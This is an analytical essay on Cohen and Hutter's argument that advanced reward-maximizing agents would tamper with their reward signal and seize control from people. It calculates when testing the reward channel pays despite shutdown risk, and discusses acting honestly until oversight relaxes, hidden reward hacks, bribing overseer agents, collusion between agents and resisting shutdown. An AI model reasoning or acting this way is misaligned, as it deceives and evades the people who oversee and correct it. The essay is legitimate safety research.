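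It is less clear that a competent agent would avoid becoming certain of the distal hypothesis. Mistaken certainty hurts an agent's performance only when the rival hypotheses lead to different results in its work. In CoinRun, that happens whenever the coin moves. With the box and the camera, it happens only when something interferes with the camera's view. The rest of the time, an agent certain of the distal hypothesis would do its job as well as one that is unsure. Cohen's own chess player is certain that reward comes from winning, and this certainty doesn't make it play worse.

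On the forum, Cohen argued more broadly that an agent that dismisses a hypothesis people find reasonable is dogmatic and would probably dismiss many other reasonable hypotheses too, which would make it less capable in general. This is a good reason to doubt that a very capable, broad agent will violate Premise 3 by accident. The argument applies less to a bias that designers deliberately aim at one kind of hypothesis, although the difficulties with the button suggest that aiming it would be hard.

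The bias would also have to favour the right hypothesis. In the interview, Cohen describes a chatbot convinced that its reward is hearing its user say things like "perfect, that's great". Its prior is so strong that it has no doubts to resolve by experiment. It could still interfere with what its microphone picks up, because hearing those words is an observation it can produce itself.

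## When testing the reward channel is worth the cost

An agent that gives the proximal hypothesis some weight must still decide whether to test it. Premise 2 is that an advanced agent makes this decision rationally, and Premise 4 is that it gives up little by testing. How small this loss must be for the test to be worthwhile depends on what the agent stands to gain.

### What information is worth

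*Model based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 2013) defines the value of information as the expected improvement in future decisions from what an agent learns by exploring, so a fact that wouldn't change any decision has no value, no matter how unsure the agent is about it. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise explains that optimal exploration reduces uncertainty only where this raises expected future reward. The magic-box agent would therefore investigate what the box is made of only if the answer affected its plans.

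A survey, *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives a formula for this value. Let $\bar q$ be the expected total reward of the plan that currently looks best, and let $q$ be the total that some other plan would really bring, which the agent doesn't know. If $q$ has finitely many possible values, perfect information about the other plan is worth

$$
\mathrm{VPI} \;=\; \sum_{q} \Pr(q)\,\max(q-\bar q,\; 0)
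$$

Testing the reward channel helps the agent only if it reveals that another plan is better than its present one. Otherwise, the agent keeps its present plan, as it would have without the test.

Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent agent always prefers to collect free evidence rather than ignore it. Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, as had Janina Hosiasson in a 1931 paper. Even an agent that gave the proximal hypothesis a one in a billion chance would hold up the sheet of paper if doing so were free. But a test that might lead people to switch the agent off isn't free, even if it takes no time or effort.

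### A worked example

Suppose honest work earns the agent a reward of 0.7 per step. If the proximal hypothesis is true, controlling what the camera sees would earn 1. If the distal hypothesis is true, giving up work to control the camera would earn only 0.2, because the world would get worse. The agent assigns probability $p$ to the proximal hypothesis, has $N$ steps left, and would lose $c$ in total reward by running the test.

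Without a test, taking control earns an average of $p + 0.2(1-p)$ a step. That beats honest work only if $p$ is above 0.625, so an agent with a small $p$ carries on working. With a test, the agent takes control if the proximal hypothesis is true and otherwise goes back to work, for an average of $0.7 + 0.3p$. The test therefore pays if

$$
0.3\,p\,N \;>\; c
$$

The survey's formula gives the same left-hand side, because taking control has a probability $p$ of bringing $0.3N$ more than honest work.

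Let $p$ be 0.01 and $c$ be 5, about as much as the agent earns in seven steps of honest work. With 10,000 steps left, the expected gain is 30, so the test is worth running, but with 100 steps left the gain is only 0.3, which is less than $c$. The break-even point is about 1,670 steps. If the agent thought the two hypotheses equally likely, 34 steps would be enough.

Cohen gives an extreme case in Hear This Idea, in which one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and the agent cares only about its next five rewards. With the same rewards as above, the gain from testing would be about 0.0000000015, and almost any test would lose the agent more reward than that. Cohen agrees that such an agent shouldn't bother testing.

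The gain from testing also depends on the reward for honest work. If that reward were 0.95 instead of 0.7, the gain at 10,000 steps would fall from 30 to 5, barely enough to justify the test. A person who types in the rewards could be generous to discourage testing, but the magic box has to display how good the world really is.

### The risk that people shut the agent down

Somebody may see the agent holding up the paper and switch it off. Let $s$ be the probability of this. The agent would then lose the reward from the rest of its honest work, about $0.7N$, so the test pays only if

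$$
0.3\,p\,N \;>\; c + 0.7\,s\,N
$$

With $p$ at 0.01, $c$ at 5 and 10,000 steps left, testing is worthwhile only if $s$ is below about 0.36 per cent, which means the agent must be more than 99.6 per cent sure that it will survive the test.

A longer horizon increases the loss from a shutdown as well as the gain from the test, so it does not necessarily make the test more attractive.

| Steps left | Expected gain if the test is safe, after cost | Highest shutdown risk at which the test pays |
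|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −2 | The test never pays |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.07% |
| 10,000 | 25 | 0.36% |
| 100,000 | 295 | 0.42% |
| 1,000,000 | 2,995 | 0.43% |

As $N$ grows, the fixed cost $c$ becomes negligible and the threshold approaches $3p/7$. If $p$ is 0.01 and the shutdown risk is 1 per cent, the agent would never run this test, even if it expected to operate for ever. Raising $p$ has much more effect than lengthening the horizon. With $p$ at 0.1 and 10,000 steps left, the agent could accept a shutdown risk of about 4 per cent.

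Cohen doesn't expect small-scale, visible tampering because people would switch the agent off, and the same reasoning counts against a visible test. In The Conversation, he and Hutter say a rational agent should test both possibilities if it can do so "without risking much reward", and the chance of a shutdown is part of that risk. Under careful supervision, the agent would need a test that people don't notice or don't mind.

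A long horizon does help the agent in one way, by giving it time to wait. Suppose the shutdown risk is 1 per cent today but would fall to 0.1 per cent after 1,000 steps of good behaviour, because people would watch less closely. Testing today has an expected net loss of 45, while testing after 1,000 steps has an expected net gain of about 16. The agent would therefore work honestly for 1,000 steps and then run the test, so its operators could learn little about its later behaviour from a clean early record.

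### What the example assumes

The example assumes that the agent can take control of the signal once the test succeeds. Suppose instead that an attempt to take control works with probability $q$, and that people switch the agent off if it fails. An agent that knew the proximal hypothesis was true would then expect an average reward of $q$ per step from the attempt and 0.7 from honest work, so it would make the attempt only if $q$ were above 0.7. Below that, the test result wouldn't change what the agent does, so the test would be worthless at any horizon unless the agent expected a better opportunity later. With $q$ at 0.8, the gain at 10,000 steps falls from 30 to 10, and the highest acceptable shutdown risk during the test falls to 0.07 per cent. The case for testing therefore relies on Premises 5 and 6, that some plan for lasting control exists and that the agent would win the contest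 over it.

The example also treats one test as conclusive, which is nearly right. If a glitch has a one in a thousand chance of faking the result, a single paper test raises $p$ from 0.01 to about 0.91, well above the 0.625 at which the agent prefers to take control. Other simplifications are that honest work always earns the same reward, that the agent values late rewards as much as early ones, and that it knows its chances of being caught. An agent unsure of those chances would use its average estimate of them.

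The example has only two hypotheses, so it doesn't cover later tests of the wire or the memory cell, but the same reasoning applies to them. An agent that already receives a reward of 1 can't earn more by learning which part of the equipment is responsible, although it might learn how to protect its reward better. Cohen says that once such an agent is almost certain of maximal reward forever, it has less reason to do something unprecedented, such as taking its computer apart, because something might go wrong. One interviewer compared this to performing brain surgery on oneself. *Embedded Agency* describes the underlying difficulty, which is that a real agent is part of what it experiments on, whereas an ideal learner like AIXI stands outside its environment and can experiment on it safely.

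### How cheap a test could be

Cohen defends Premise 4 at more length in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. He says the test must have a small cost under both hypotheses. The paper test meets this condition. If reward follows the box, covering the camera for a moment doesn't change the display. If reward follows the camera, a sheet that reads 0.90 raises the reward while it is there. A test that required neglecting work for a month would lose a lot of reward under the distal hypothesis, which at first has nearly all the weight.

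Cohen's main argument is that anyone who claims a test would require an agent to give up at least a certain amount of reward should have to support that claim. The claim implies that the agent couldn't get the same information by giving up less. For an extremely capable agent, this means ruling out a huge number of possible plans. He doubts that human operators have the power and brilliance to block every experiment that would sacrifice little reward.

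This argument is convincing about time and effort. A one-step test loses at most about 0.7 in honest work, and with that loss the break-even horizon falls from about 1,670 steps to about 230. The argument is weaker about the risk of a shutdown, because operators can deter tests without making them impossible. With $p$ at 0.01, they only have to make the agent believe that every test carries a shutdown risk of at least 0.43 per cent. But the agent has to believe this of every test it can think of, including those that seem innocent. For example, it might suggest that the operators calibrate the camera with a printed card, and they might welcome the suggestion.

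Cohen defends premise 2 because he thinks it would be hard to act extremely competently while choosing badly what to learn about. He designed a pessimistic agent that violates the premise. It judges each plan by the worst outcome that any of its plausible world-models predicts, so a small chance that an untried test ends in disaster can outweigh any expected gain.

Cohen's essay, which he entered for a prize, also gives probabilities that the two premises fail for very advanced agents whose developers don't try to avoid his argument. He allows a 30 per cent chance that Premise 4 fails for at least 30 per cent of these agents, and a 3 per cent chance that it fails for at least 90 per cent. For Premise 2, he allows a 40 per cent chance that it fails for at least 40 per cent of them, and a 5 per cent chance that it fails for at least 90 per cent. He deliberately chose optimistic figures, so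 they reflect how much he is prepared to grant a critic rather than what he thinks most likely.

Real programs can't do the full calculation that Premise 2 describes. According to *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, the work of a complete search grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead. With ten possible states, looking five steps ahead means considering something like 100,000 possibilities, and looking twenty steps ahead means 10²⁰. The survey describes several shortcuts, and they affect the paper test differently:

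- One method, from Dearden and others, counts only what the agent would learn from its next action. Such an agent might never begin an experiment with several stages. Finding a pen, writing a number and carrying the sheet to the camera teach it nothing until the last stage.
- Another method draws one hypothesis at random, according to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. With $p$ at 0.01, this agent would act on the proximal hypothesis in about one draw in a hundred. It would cover the camera without having weighed the cost or the shutdown risk at all.

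The second agent violates Premise 2 but still interferes with its reward. An agent that satisfies the premise might learn which hypothesis is correct, or act on the proximal hypothesis, without deliberately running an experiment.

### Waiting for a fault

The agent could instead wait for a fault to make the camera's number differ from the box's. Suppose this happens once in 1,000 steps on average, and the agent has another way of seeing the box. It would wait for about 1,000 of its 10,000 steps, and its expected gain from taking control after that would be 27. The deliberate test has a net expected gain of 25, so waiting is slightly better even if nobody would have noticed the test.

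If faults occur only once in 10,000 steps on average, there is a 37 per cent chance that none arrives in time. Waiting is then worth about 11, which is still as good as a deliberate test with a 0.2 per cent risk of shutdown.

People's mistakes can provide the same evidence. Cohen's essay discusses a proposal to train chatbots to make only true statements, using examples that people have labelled as true or false. He notes that any mistake in the labels would refute the hypothesis that the labels track the truth. If a satisfied person means to type 0.9 but types 0.09, the agent likewise gets evidence that its reward follows the number entered at the keyboard rather than the person's satisfaction.

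Waiting for a fault therefore only delays the argument's conclusion, unless the channel works almost perfectly for the agent's whole horizon. It also makes Premise 4 less important, since the agent can learn from a fault even if deliberate tests aren't worth running. The delay gives the operators more time, but they lose a possible warning, because the agent learns what determines its reward without doing anything suspicious.

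### Serving both hypotheses at once

An unsure agent could look for a plan that earns well whichever hypothesis is true. Honest work with a clear view of the box is one, since it earns 0.7 either way. A more ambitious plan is to put a 1 in front of the camera and also keep improving the world. If the extra effort lowers the number on the box by $d$, this plan beats honest work when

$$
p + (1-p)(0.7-d) \;>\; 0.7, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad d \;<\; \frac{0.3\,p}{1-p}
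$$

With $p$ at 0.01, the agent can afford to lower the number by about 0.003.

But this plan soon stops being a compromise. Once the 1 is in front of the camera, the next reward is either 1 or about 0.7, so the agent learns which hypothesis is true, just as it would from the paper test. If the reward is 1, the agent no longer has a reason to keep improving the world, except where that helps to protect the camera.

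The compromise lasts only if the agent can't see the results. Cohen's essay describes an agent that knows it has stopped seeing its rewards but still tries to maximize the reward it would have received. No experiment can then distinguish the two hypotheses. Cohen concedes that the 2022 argument must assume that a test is possible, which the article didn't state separately. He excuses the omission on the technical ground that an impossible test can be treated as having infinite cost, so Premise 4 fails.

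This agent maximizes an average of the two possible rewards, weighted by their probabilities. Cohen expects that a sufficiently capable one would come close to maximizing both. It would put a 1 in front of the camera and use vast resources both to protect it and to raise the number on the box. The modest conclusion still holds, because the agent interferes with its reward, but the strong conclusion no longer follows, because letting people die would presumably lower the number on the box.

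How well people would fare depends on how much the two aims compete. When $p$ is 0.99, raising the camera's expected reading by 0.001 is worth as much to the agent as raising the number on the box by about 0.1. Cohen replies that neither reward can exceed 1, so neither aim can overwhelm the other. That is reassuring if the camera becomes nearly safe while plenty of resources remain, but less so if each small improvement in the camera's safety keeps taking resources that people need. Cohen also doesn't expect many developers to give up an agent's ability to keep learning without a good reason.

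### Working out the answer from general knowledge

The agent might also use what it knows about cameras and computers to infer where its reward comes from. Reading a manual takes almost no effort and is unlikely to alarm anyone.

In Hear This Idea, Cohen mentions a related ability when he compares reinforcement learning with evolution. Evolution could prepare people only for situations that had occurred, which didn't include sperm banks. A program with a learned model of the world can also train on imaginary situations. An agent could therefore imagine holding up the paper, but the imagined reward would only reflect what its world-models already predict. If it gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of 0.01, the reward will follow the paper in one of every hundred imagined trials. The agent can use imagination to work out the consequences of its beliefs, but it has to get evidence from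 what it has learned about real machines.

Such knowledge can make a real test more attractive or unnecessary, depending on how much it changes the agent's beliefs. The next table uses the rewards from the worked example, with 10,000 steps left.

| Probability of the proximal hypothesis after reading | What the agent would do without a test | Value of a test, before its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Work honestly | 30 |
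| 0.3 | Work honestly | 900 |
| 0.9 | Take control | 500 |
| 0.9999 | Take control | 0.5 |

At 0.3, the agent would accept a shutdown risk of about 11 per cent to run a test. At 0.9, it would take control even without a test, but testing is still worthwhile because it might keep the agent from giving up honest work for nothing. At 0.9999, a test that costs 5 is no longer worthwhile, and the agent takes control without testing.

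So general knowledge can lead to the 2022 paper's conclusion even if no experiment is worth running. Developers could keep documents about the agent's construction away from it, but an agent whose job is to maintain computers would probably work out how its own computer handles a number.

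## From controlling the signal to shutting people out

Once an agent has learned that its reward depends on what the camera sees, it could hold up a sheet of paper with a 1 on it and do nothing more. People could then switch off the useless machine. The strong conclusion, that people don't survive, requires the agent to gain control that people can't undo and then use up the energy they need to live.

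### Whether the agent could win

Whether premise 5 holds, that some plan for lasting control exists, depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can only move chess pieces may have no such plan, while one that can send messages might persuade people to act for it. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen says that with a rich enough set of actions it is "probably possible to take over the world", and that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably find out how.

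An interviewer pointed out that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, and Cohen agreed that it is hard. Those groups faced opponents about as clever as themselves, so their failure is weak evidence against premise 6, which concerns a player much better than its opponents. But people would start this contest with a large advantage, since they own the power stations and can reach the off switch.

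In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen uses "sufficiently advanced" to describe an AI that could take over the world if it wanted to. To do that, an AI has to control enough infrastructure that people can't destroy it even with conventional weapons. He doesn't expect merely human-level AI to threaten human survival, except by helping to build something more advanced.

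This makes Premises 5 and 6 almost true by definition, because an agent with no winning plan wouldn't count as sufficiently advanced. The doubt is then whether anybody will build an agent that does count. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, defends the claim that somebody will with separate premises, including two that are not among Cohen's six: that people could practically build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100, and that incentives and coordination problems will lead somebody to build it if they can.

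Cohen allows that either premise could fail. His deliberately optimistic estimates are a 15 per cent chance that Premise 5 fails for at least a tenth of extremely advanced agents whose developers ignore his argument, and a 5 per cent chance that Premise 6 fails for at least a hundredth of them. Neither failure would save people by itself, because the remaining agents could still take over. Survival in his tally depends on whether every such agent violates at least one of the six premises, and he gives that a 10 per cent chance.

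### What the agent stands to lose

Cohen doubts that less advanced agents would cause similar trouble on a smaller scale, because people would shut them down.

That reasoning assumes that a well-behaved agent keeps running. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.7 a year from honest work and would get 1 a year if it took control. If people never replace it, it should risk a shutdown only if its attempt has more than a 70 per cent chance of success. But operators replace old systems. If they replace this one after ten years, honest work brings a total reward of 7, while a million years of control would bring a million. The attempt is then worth the risk at any chance of success above seven in a million.

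If an agent's horizon runs past its replacement date, it could do better still by working honestly until just before that date, when it has almost nothing left to lose. In that case, people might well see failed attempts to intervene by agents too weak to satisfy Premise 6, which would give them the warning that Cohen doesn't expect.

### Overwriting the memory cell

Taking over the world seems an indirect way for an agent to get a high reward. The interviewers suggested that an agent able to build a defence against comets could surely edit its own program, or set the memory cell that holds its reward to 1.

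Cohen replied that changing the memory cell would not be enough under any hypothesis consistent with the agent's experience. Even if reward is the value in the cell, the agent would expect people to notice the change and shut it down, perhaps the next day. One day at a reward of 1 gives less total reward than a day and a half at 0.7 without tampering. The interviewer still thought the easier hack should come first. Cohen answered that the agent would have to take control in any case, to stop people from resetting the cell or running a different program on the computer.

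A hack is more attractive to the agent if people can't see it. If the agent keeps working normally while its cell reads 1, it collects 10 reward-years before its replacement instead of 7, so the hack is worthwhile if the chance of immediate detection is below 30 per cent. Cohen thinks that events without recognisable effects don't matter much strategically. This is fair when applied to the contest for control, because an agent with a hidden hack still has nearly a million reward-years to gain from lasting control. Even if the interviewer is right about the order of events, the outcome could be the same.

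The interviewers also suggested that the agent could alter its own mind, either by deleting its memories of low rewards or by making itself believe the distal hypothesis and so becoming the agent its designers wanted. But the agent judges any change to itself by the reward its present hypotheses predict. Forgetting low rewards wouldn't raise later ones, and forcing itself to discard a hypothesis that the evidence supports could leave it unable to collect reward it now knows how to get.

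### Why a safe position isn't safe enough

Suppose the agent has sealed off the camera, put a 1 in front of it and made sure that nobody can interfere. One interviewer thought that these modest defences would be enough. Cohen asked what would happen if a comet came, since it could still destroy the camera even if nobody could interfere.

People tend to feel that using energy is bad in itself, he said, but it is unclear how anyone would build that feeling into an agent. The agent chooses actions only by their expected reward, so it would use more energy if that made the camera even slightly safer. Cohen and Hutter therefore conclude in The Conversation that no energy would be left for people.

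Cohen's figures in the interview allow a calculation. Suppose the agent has a one in a million chance of losing its reward over the next million years, and a better defence would cut this to one in ten million. If a failure would cost the whole million years of reward, the improvement is worth

$$
\left(10^{-6} - 10^{-7}\right) \times 1{,}000{,}000 \;=\; 0.9 \text{ reward-years.}
$$

The same reduction is worth very little to an agent that looks only one year ahead. Discounting also lowers the reduction's value, as the table shows for different ways of weighting the future.

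| How the agent counts future reward | Total reward at stake | Value of the better defence |
|---|---|---|
| One year only | 1 reward-year | 28 seconds of reward |
| Each year counts 10% less than the one before | 10 reward-years | 5 minutes |
| Each year counts 1% less than the one before | 100 reward-years | 47 minutes |
| A million years, all counted equally | 1,000,000 reward-years | 0.9 years |

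Maximizing average reward instead of total reward makes no difference over a fixed period, because dividing every plan's total by the same number of years doesn't change how the plans rank.

The result depends on whether "one in a million" is the chance of failure over the whole period, as in the table, or in each year. If it were the yearly chance, the agent would probably lose its reward at some point in the million years, and a tenfold reduction in the risk would be worth about 320,000 reward-years. Asteroids and cosmic rays pose this kind of yearly risk. So the agent has a strong reason to build its first good defences, but a much weaker reason to keep improving them once the total risk is tiny.

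### Costs and dangers of the defence

The calculation assumes that the agent loses no reward by mounting the defence. Suppose it loses 0.05 reward-years for every tenfold reduction in risk. The step from one in a million to one in ten million gains 0.9 reward-years, and the next gains 0.09, so both are worthwhile. The one after that gains only 0.009, so the agent stops. Even a small fixed loss per step therefore ends the improvements, although the agent might have used a great deal of energy by then.

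It is hard to design a penalty that would reliably limit the agent's energy use. Designers could subtract the penalty from the reward, but an agent that controls the reward signal would no longer receive it. They could instead write the penalty into the rule that picks actions and measure energy use with an electricity meter. However, the meter is another physical channel that the agent could interfere with. A penalty for each command the agent sends wouldn't need a meter, but a few commands can start a very large project.

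Danger created by the defence is harder to avoid. If building it has a probability $r$ of destroying everything the agent has gained, the agent should go ahead only if

$$
r \;<\; 10^{-6} - 10^{-7} \;=\; 0.0000009.
$$

The horizon cancels out because it multiplies both sides. However far ahead the agent looks, it should work on its defences only if it is more than 99.9999 per cent sure that the work won't backfire.

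Cohen uses a similar point to explain why an agent that is almost certain of its reward wouldn't take its own computer apart. He doesn't apply it to the energy argument, but seizing the world's remaining energy would also be unprecedented. He could reply that an agent can build and test a comet defence far from its camera, whereas opening its computer immediately puts the reward at risk. That seems right for comets, but less so for a campaign against billions of people, who would fight back.

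### The price of leaving people alone

The argument also requires that spending the last of the energy on defence still makes the camera safer. Suppose that the risk is inversely proportional to the energy spent on defence, and that spending all of it reduces the risk to one in ten million. If the agent leaves 1 per cent of the energy to people, its risk rises by about one in a billion. Over a million years, that is an expected loss of about nine hours of reward.

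If the agent also collected energy in space, people's share might be one part in a billion, and the agent would lose about three thousandths of a second by sparing them. A pure reward maximizer still wouldn't give up even this much for nothing in return, so Cohen and Hutter's conclusion formally holds. But the agent's reason to starve people would be extremely weak, and almost any reason to spare them would outweigh it.

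Removing people could also put the agent's reward at risk. With 1 per cent of the energy at stake, the agent should leave people alone if driving them out would raise its chance of losing the reward by more than about one in a billion. But living people might one day damage the camera. If the chance of that is one in a million, it matters a thousand times more to the agent than the energy does. Nobody can estimate these probabilities, but the example suggests that people would be in more danger because they might interfere than because they use energy.

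People might also offer the agent a bargain before it has won, such as a permanent reward of 1 in return for work. In the forum discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, one participant mentions the view that AIs would compromise with humans rather than extinguish them. But nobody alive can guarantee the magic-box agent what people will do in a million years. The agent might accept the offer while it is weak and break the agreement when it no longer needs people's cooperation.

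### Rival agents

Developers will probably run many advanced agents, which might keep one another in check. Cohen considers two versions of this idea.

In one version, people use agents somewhat cleverer than themselves to oversee a much more advanced agent. Cohen assumes that the overseers also satisfy Premises 1 to 4, so each would take control of its own reward if it could. The advanced agent can then offer to run code that takes over the world and gives them all maximal reward forever, as long as the overseers keep quiet. Cohen sees no reason for them to refuse, and adding more layers of overseers doesn't help, because the same offer works on each layer.

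Cohen assumes that the overseers believe the promise. But after winning, the advanced agent would have the same reason to take the energy that protects the overseers' rewards as it has to take people's energy. Suppose that an overseer earns 0.9 a year for honest reports and gets nothing if the advanced agent breaks its promise. If the overseer expects its job to last as long as the promised reward, it should accept only if it thinks the promise is more than 90 per cent likely to hold. If it expects people to replace it after ten years, a probability of nine in a million is enough. Cohen's claim is therefore convincing for overseers with long horizons and short careers. An overseer with a short horizon would gain little from a promise about the distant future.

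In the other version, two agents are about equally advanced and neither can defeat the other. Cohen expects them to cooperate in securing both rewards and to leave people out. Most of what they would build, such as a comet defence, protects them both. The upper limit on reward supports his view, because sharing could give each agent nearly 1 a year, while fighting would give each an average of 0.5 if they had even chances of winning and the loser got nothing.

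An interviewer suggested designing one agent to thwart the other. Cohen thought this would be unstable, like hoping that two basketball players shooting from opposite sides will make their balls collide above the basket every time, though he admitted that he couldn't really justify the comparison. His more concrete reason was that if both agents act mainly by showing text to people, whichever one persuades its readers that the other is out to get them gains a huge advantage. People might benefit from the warning for a while, but they would end up relying on an agent with no rival left.

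### Premises the strong conclusion adds

The forum commenter who described the monk could follow the argument as far as agents intervening in their reward, but couldn't see how catastrophe follows from the six premises alone. The calculations above support this complaint. The strong conclusion needs at least the following as well:

- The agent counts reward over a very long period with little discounting.
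- People don't discover and stop the plan before it succeeds. One could read this into Premise 6, since hiding a plan is part of playing the game well.
- More energy keeps making the signal safer, and getting it adds less danger than it removes.
- No arrangement that leaves people alive is at least as good for the agent.

Cohen does include the long horizon, as part of his description of the agent. His essay is about agents "planning over the long-term", and *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* also presents the 2022 conclusion as being about long-term planning agents. In the interview, he says that Premise 4 fails if the horizon is short. That point doesn't cover an agent that learns where its reward comes from without an experiment, but a short horizon would still give such an agent little reason to build a fortress.

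Permanent disempowerment may require fewer of the missing premises than extinction does. An agent might need only a long horizon and a good enough chance of success to take control away from people permanently. Whether it then lets them die depends on the much smaller quantities in the energy argument. Dung's conclusion is about permanent disempowerment, with extinction as one example, and the 2022 argument supports that broader outcome better than it supports extinction.

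### Power without the ambiguity

One of the interviewers wondered whether the two hypotheses about reward mattered much to the argument. Even an agent with the right goal, he said, would have reason to seize power as long as somebody might interfere with it. Cohen partly agreed, since an agent convinced of the distal hypothesis might also seek power.

The ambiguity does affect what the agent does with its power. Both agents might resist being switched off, but only the one that serves the box has a reason to keep people alive. It would presumably lose most of its reward by starving them, since the box shows how good the world is and a world where everybody has died would score badly. The agent that protects the camera loses nine hours of reward by leaving people 1 per cent of the energy.

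A badly chosen reward could also produce an agent that has no use for living people. A better measure might fix that problem, but it wouldn't remove the ambiguity.

### Formal conditions for catastrophe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* studies the more general case, in which a very capable agent maximizes a proxy $\hat r$ for the designer's true reward $r^*$. It defines catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The first is an agent that knows nothing and acts arbitrarily, like a robot with an untrained network, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The second is an agent that knows the world well but maximizes a reward function unrelated to what the designer values. This agent might rearrange the world beyond recognition.

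Performance counts as catastrophic if its expected true reward is below a threshold $V^\dagger$ that lies between these baselines. The main theorem gives the least information that a proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent is to reach the threshold:

$$
\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\right)
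$$

- $\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r)$ is the number of bits that the proxy conveys about the true reward.
- $p$ is the highest chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome.
- $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of true reward when the agent maximizes the best goal that anyone could choose without information about the designer's values or the environment.
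- $\mathrm{Bern}(x)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $x$, and $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how different two such coins are.

If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5 and $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ is 0.001, the difference between the coins is about 4 bits. If $p$ is one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 4 million bits about the true reward, or half a megabyte. The factor $1/p$ appears because the designer doesn't know in advance which good outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so must identify many of them.

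Half a megabyte is not much information. The paper's example, an agent that maintains a company's software, reaches millions or billions of terabytes by supposing that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes. But the theorem counts only the bits needed to pick out a *safe* outcome, which is about ten if one outcome in a thousand is safe. The required information would be impossibly large only if safe outcomes were extraordinarily rare or each particular outcome were extraordinarily hard to reach.

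An agent that maximizes the camera's reading would have far less than even half a megabyte of information about what people value, because "keep a 1 in front of the camera" conveys almost none. Under the theorem's conditions, its performance would be catastrophic. Two of those conditions limit how much this result supports Cohen's argument. The true rewards of different outcomes must be independent, so that learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other. The paper relaxes this by grouping outcomes that share the same reward, but the groups must still be independent. The set of results the agent can bring about must also give no hint of what the designer values, though it might give a good hint in a world that people have already arranged to suit themselves.

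The theorem also doesn't prove that an arbitrary goal is dangerous. In the situations the paper is concerned with, $\bar V$ is close to zero and doing nothing useful is much better, which the paper supports with examples such as the robot. Cohen and Hutter's energy argument is meant to explain why a powerful agent with an unrelated goal would leave people so badly off. The two arguments are therefore complementary, but the theorem can't replace the energy argument. The theorem also doesn't require a catastrophe to kill everyone. In the paper's electricity grid example, the feared result is a catastrophic blackout, after a software agent with the goal of reducing outages loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns and modifies the simulator that tests its code.

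Both theorems assume that the designer fixes the reward function before the agent learns about its environment. Cohen's agent keeps learning what determines its reward, so the assumption applies to it only once it has concluded that the signal does. The paper leaves open what happens if designers keep updating the objective, and whether trained systems that no longer learn would behave as if they had an objective.

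Another theorem concerns agents with limited capabilities. The agent is penalised for moving away from the policies that are best for someone who knows nothing. If some of those policies may really be better than others, then however few bits the designer can provide, there is some proxy and some strength of penalty for which the agent does better than those policies. The theorem doesn't show designers how to find that proxy and penalty for a particular agent.

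## Whether limited planners inherit the conclusion

The agent that guards its camera for a million years considers risks of one in a billion and never miscalculates. Real programs will consider fewer hypotheses, calculate less precisely and have less time to plan. Some of these limits undermine a premise of the argument, while others only delay the outcome it predicts.

### AIXI and why nobody can run it

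Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, follows the Bayesian rule for choosing actions, with every computable environment in its set of world-models. *Embedded Agency* gives its formula:

$$
a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\dots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}
$$

Here $k$ is the present step, $m$ is the last one, and $a$, $o$ and $r$ are actions, observations and rewards. Each $q$ is a program that might be running the world, $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, and $U$ is a universal computer that runs it. The sum on the right adds up the weights of all programs that would output a particular series of observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions. The alternating sums and maxima represent the assumption that the agent will choose the best action at every later step, given what it has seen by then.

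There are infinitely many such programs, and no general method can tell whether a program will ever produce its next output. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that a computer can't even approach the right choice of action by revising its choice repeatedly until it settles. One reason is that two actions may be exactly equally good, and a finite calculation can't always establish that. Another is that the usual formula for an endless horizon includes only futures in which the agent survives forever.

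A computer can approach a version of AIXI that accepts any plan within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best, if that version calculates a plan's value differently. But nobody can know how long the computer would have to run before its answer was close.

### Missing hypotheses and inexact updating

Premise 1 requires only that the agent generate hypotheses as well as people do, which is far less than AIXI can do. A learner that can represent cameras and numbers can represent the proximal hypothesis. The premise fails for a learner that can't represent them, such as one whose world-models contain only the squares of a game board.

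More often, a real learner will have only a rough version of the right hypothesis, but it can still predict well. If it gives the proximal hypothesis an initial probability of 0.01, then under Bayes' rule its predictions can fall behind those of the proximal hypothesis by at most 6.6 bits in total, which is less than the roughly ten bits that a single paper test supplies. This limit holds however long the learner runs and whether or not any of its hypotheses is exactly true.

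That guarantee covers the learner's predictions, not its actions. *Embedded Agency* warns that when the true world is missing from the set, the weights may oscillate forever and the learner may be wrong about what causes what. For example, an agent that holds up its sheet of paper also casts a shadow, and it might conclude that the shadow caused the higher reward. Further experiments would probably correct this mistake, but the agent may not need the correction, since believing that "holding up a high number brings a high reward" is enough to make it tamper.

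*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI doesn't consider environments that contain a second AIXI, so guarantees that assume the true environment is among those it considers don't apply there. This makes AIXI a poor guide to contests between equally advanced agents. It matters less for premise 6, which is about a contest with weaker opponents, if a computable model can describe those opponents.

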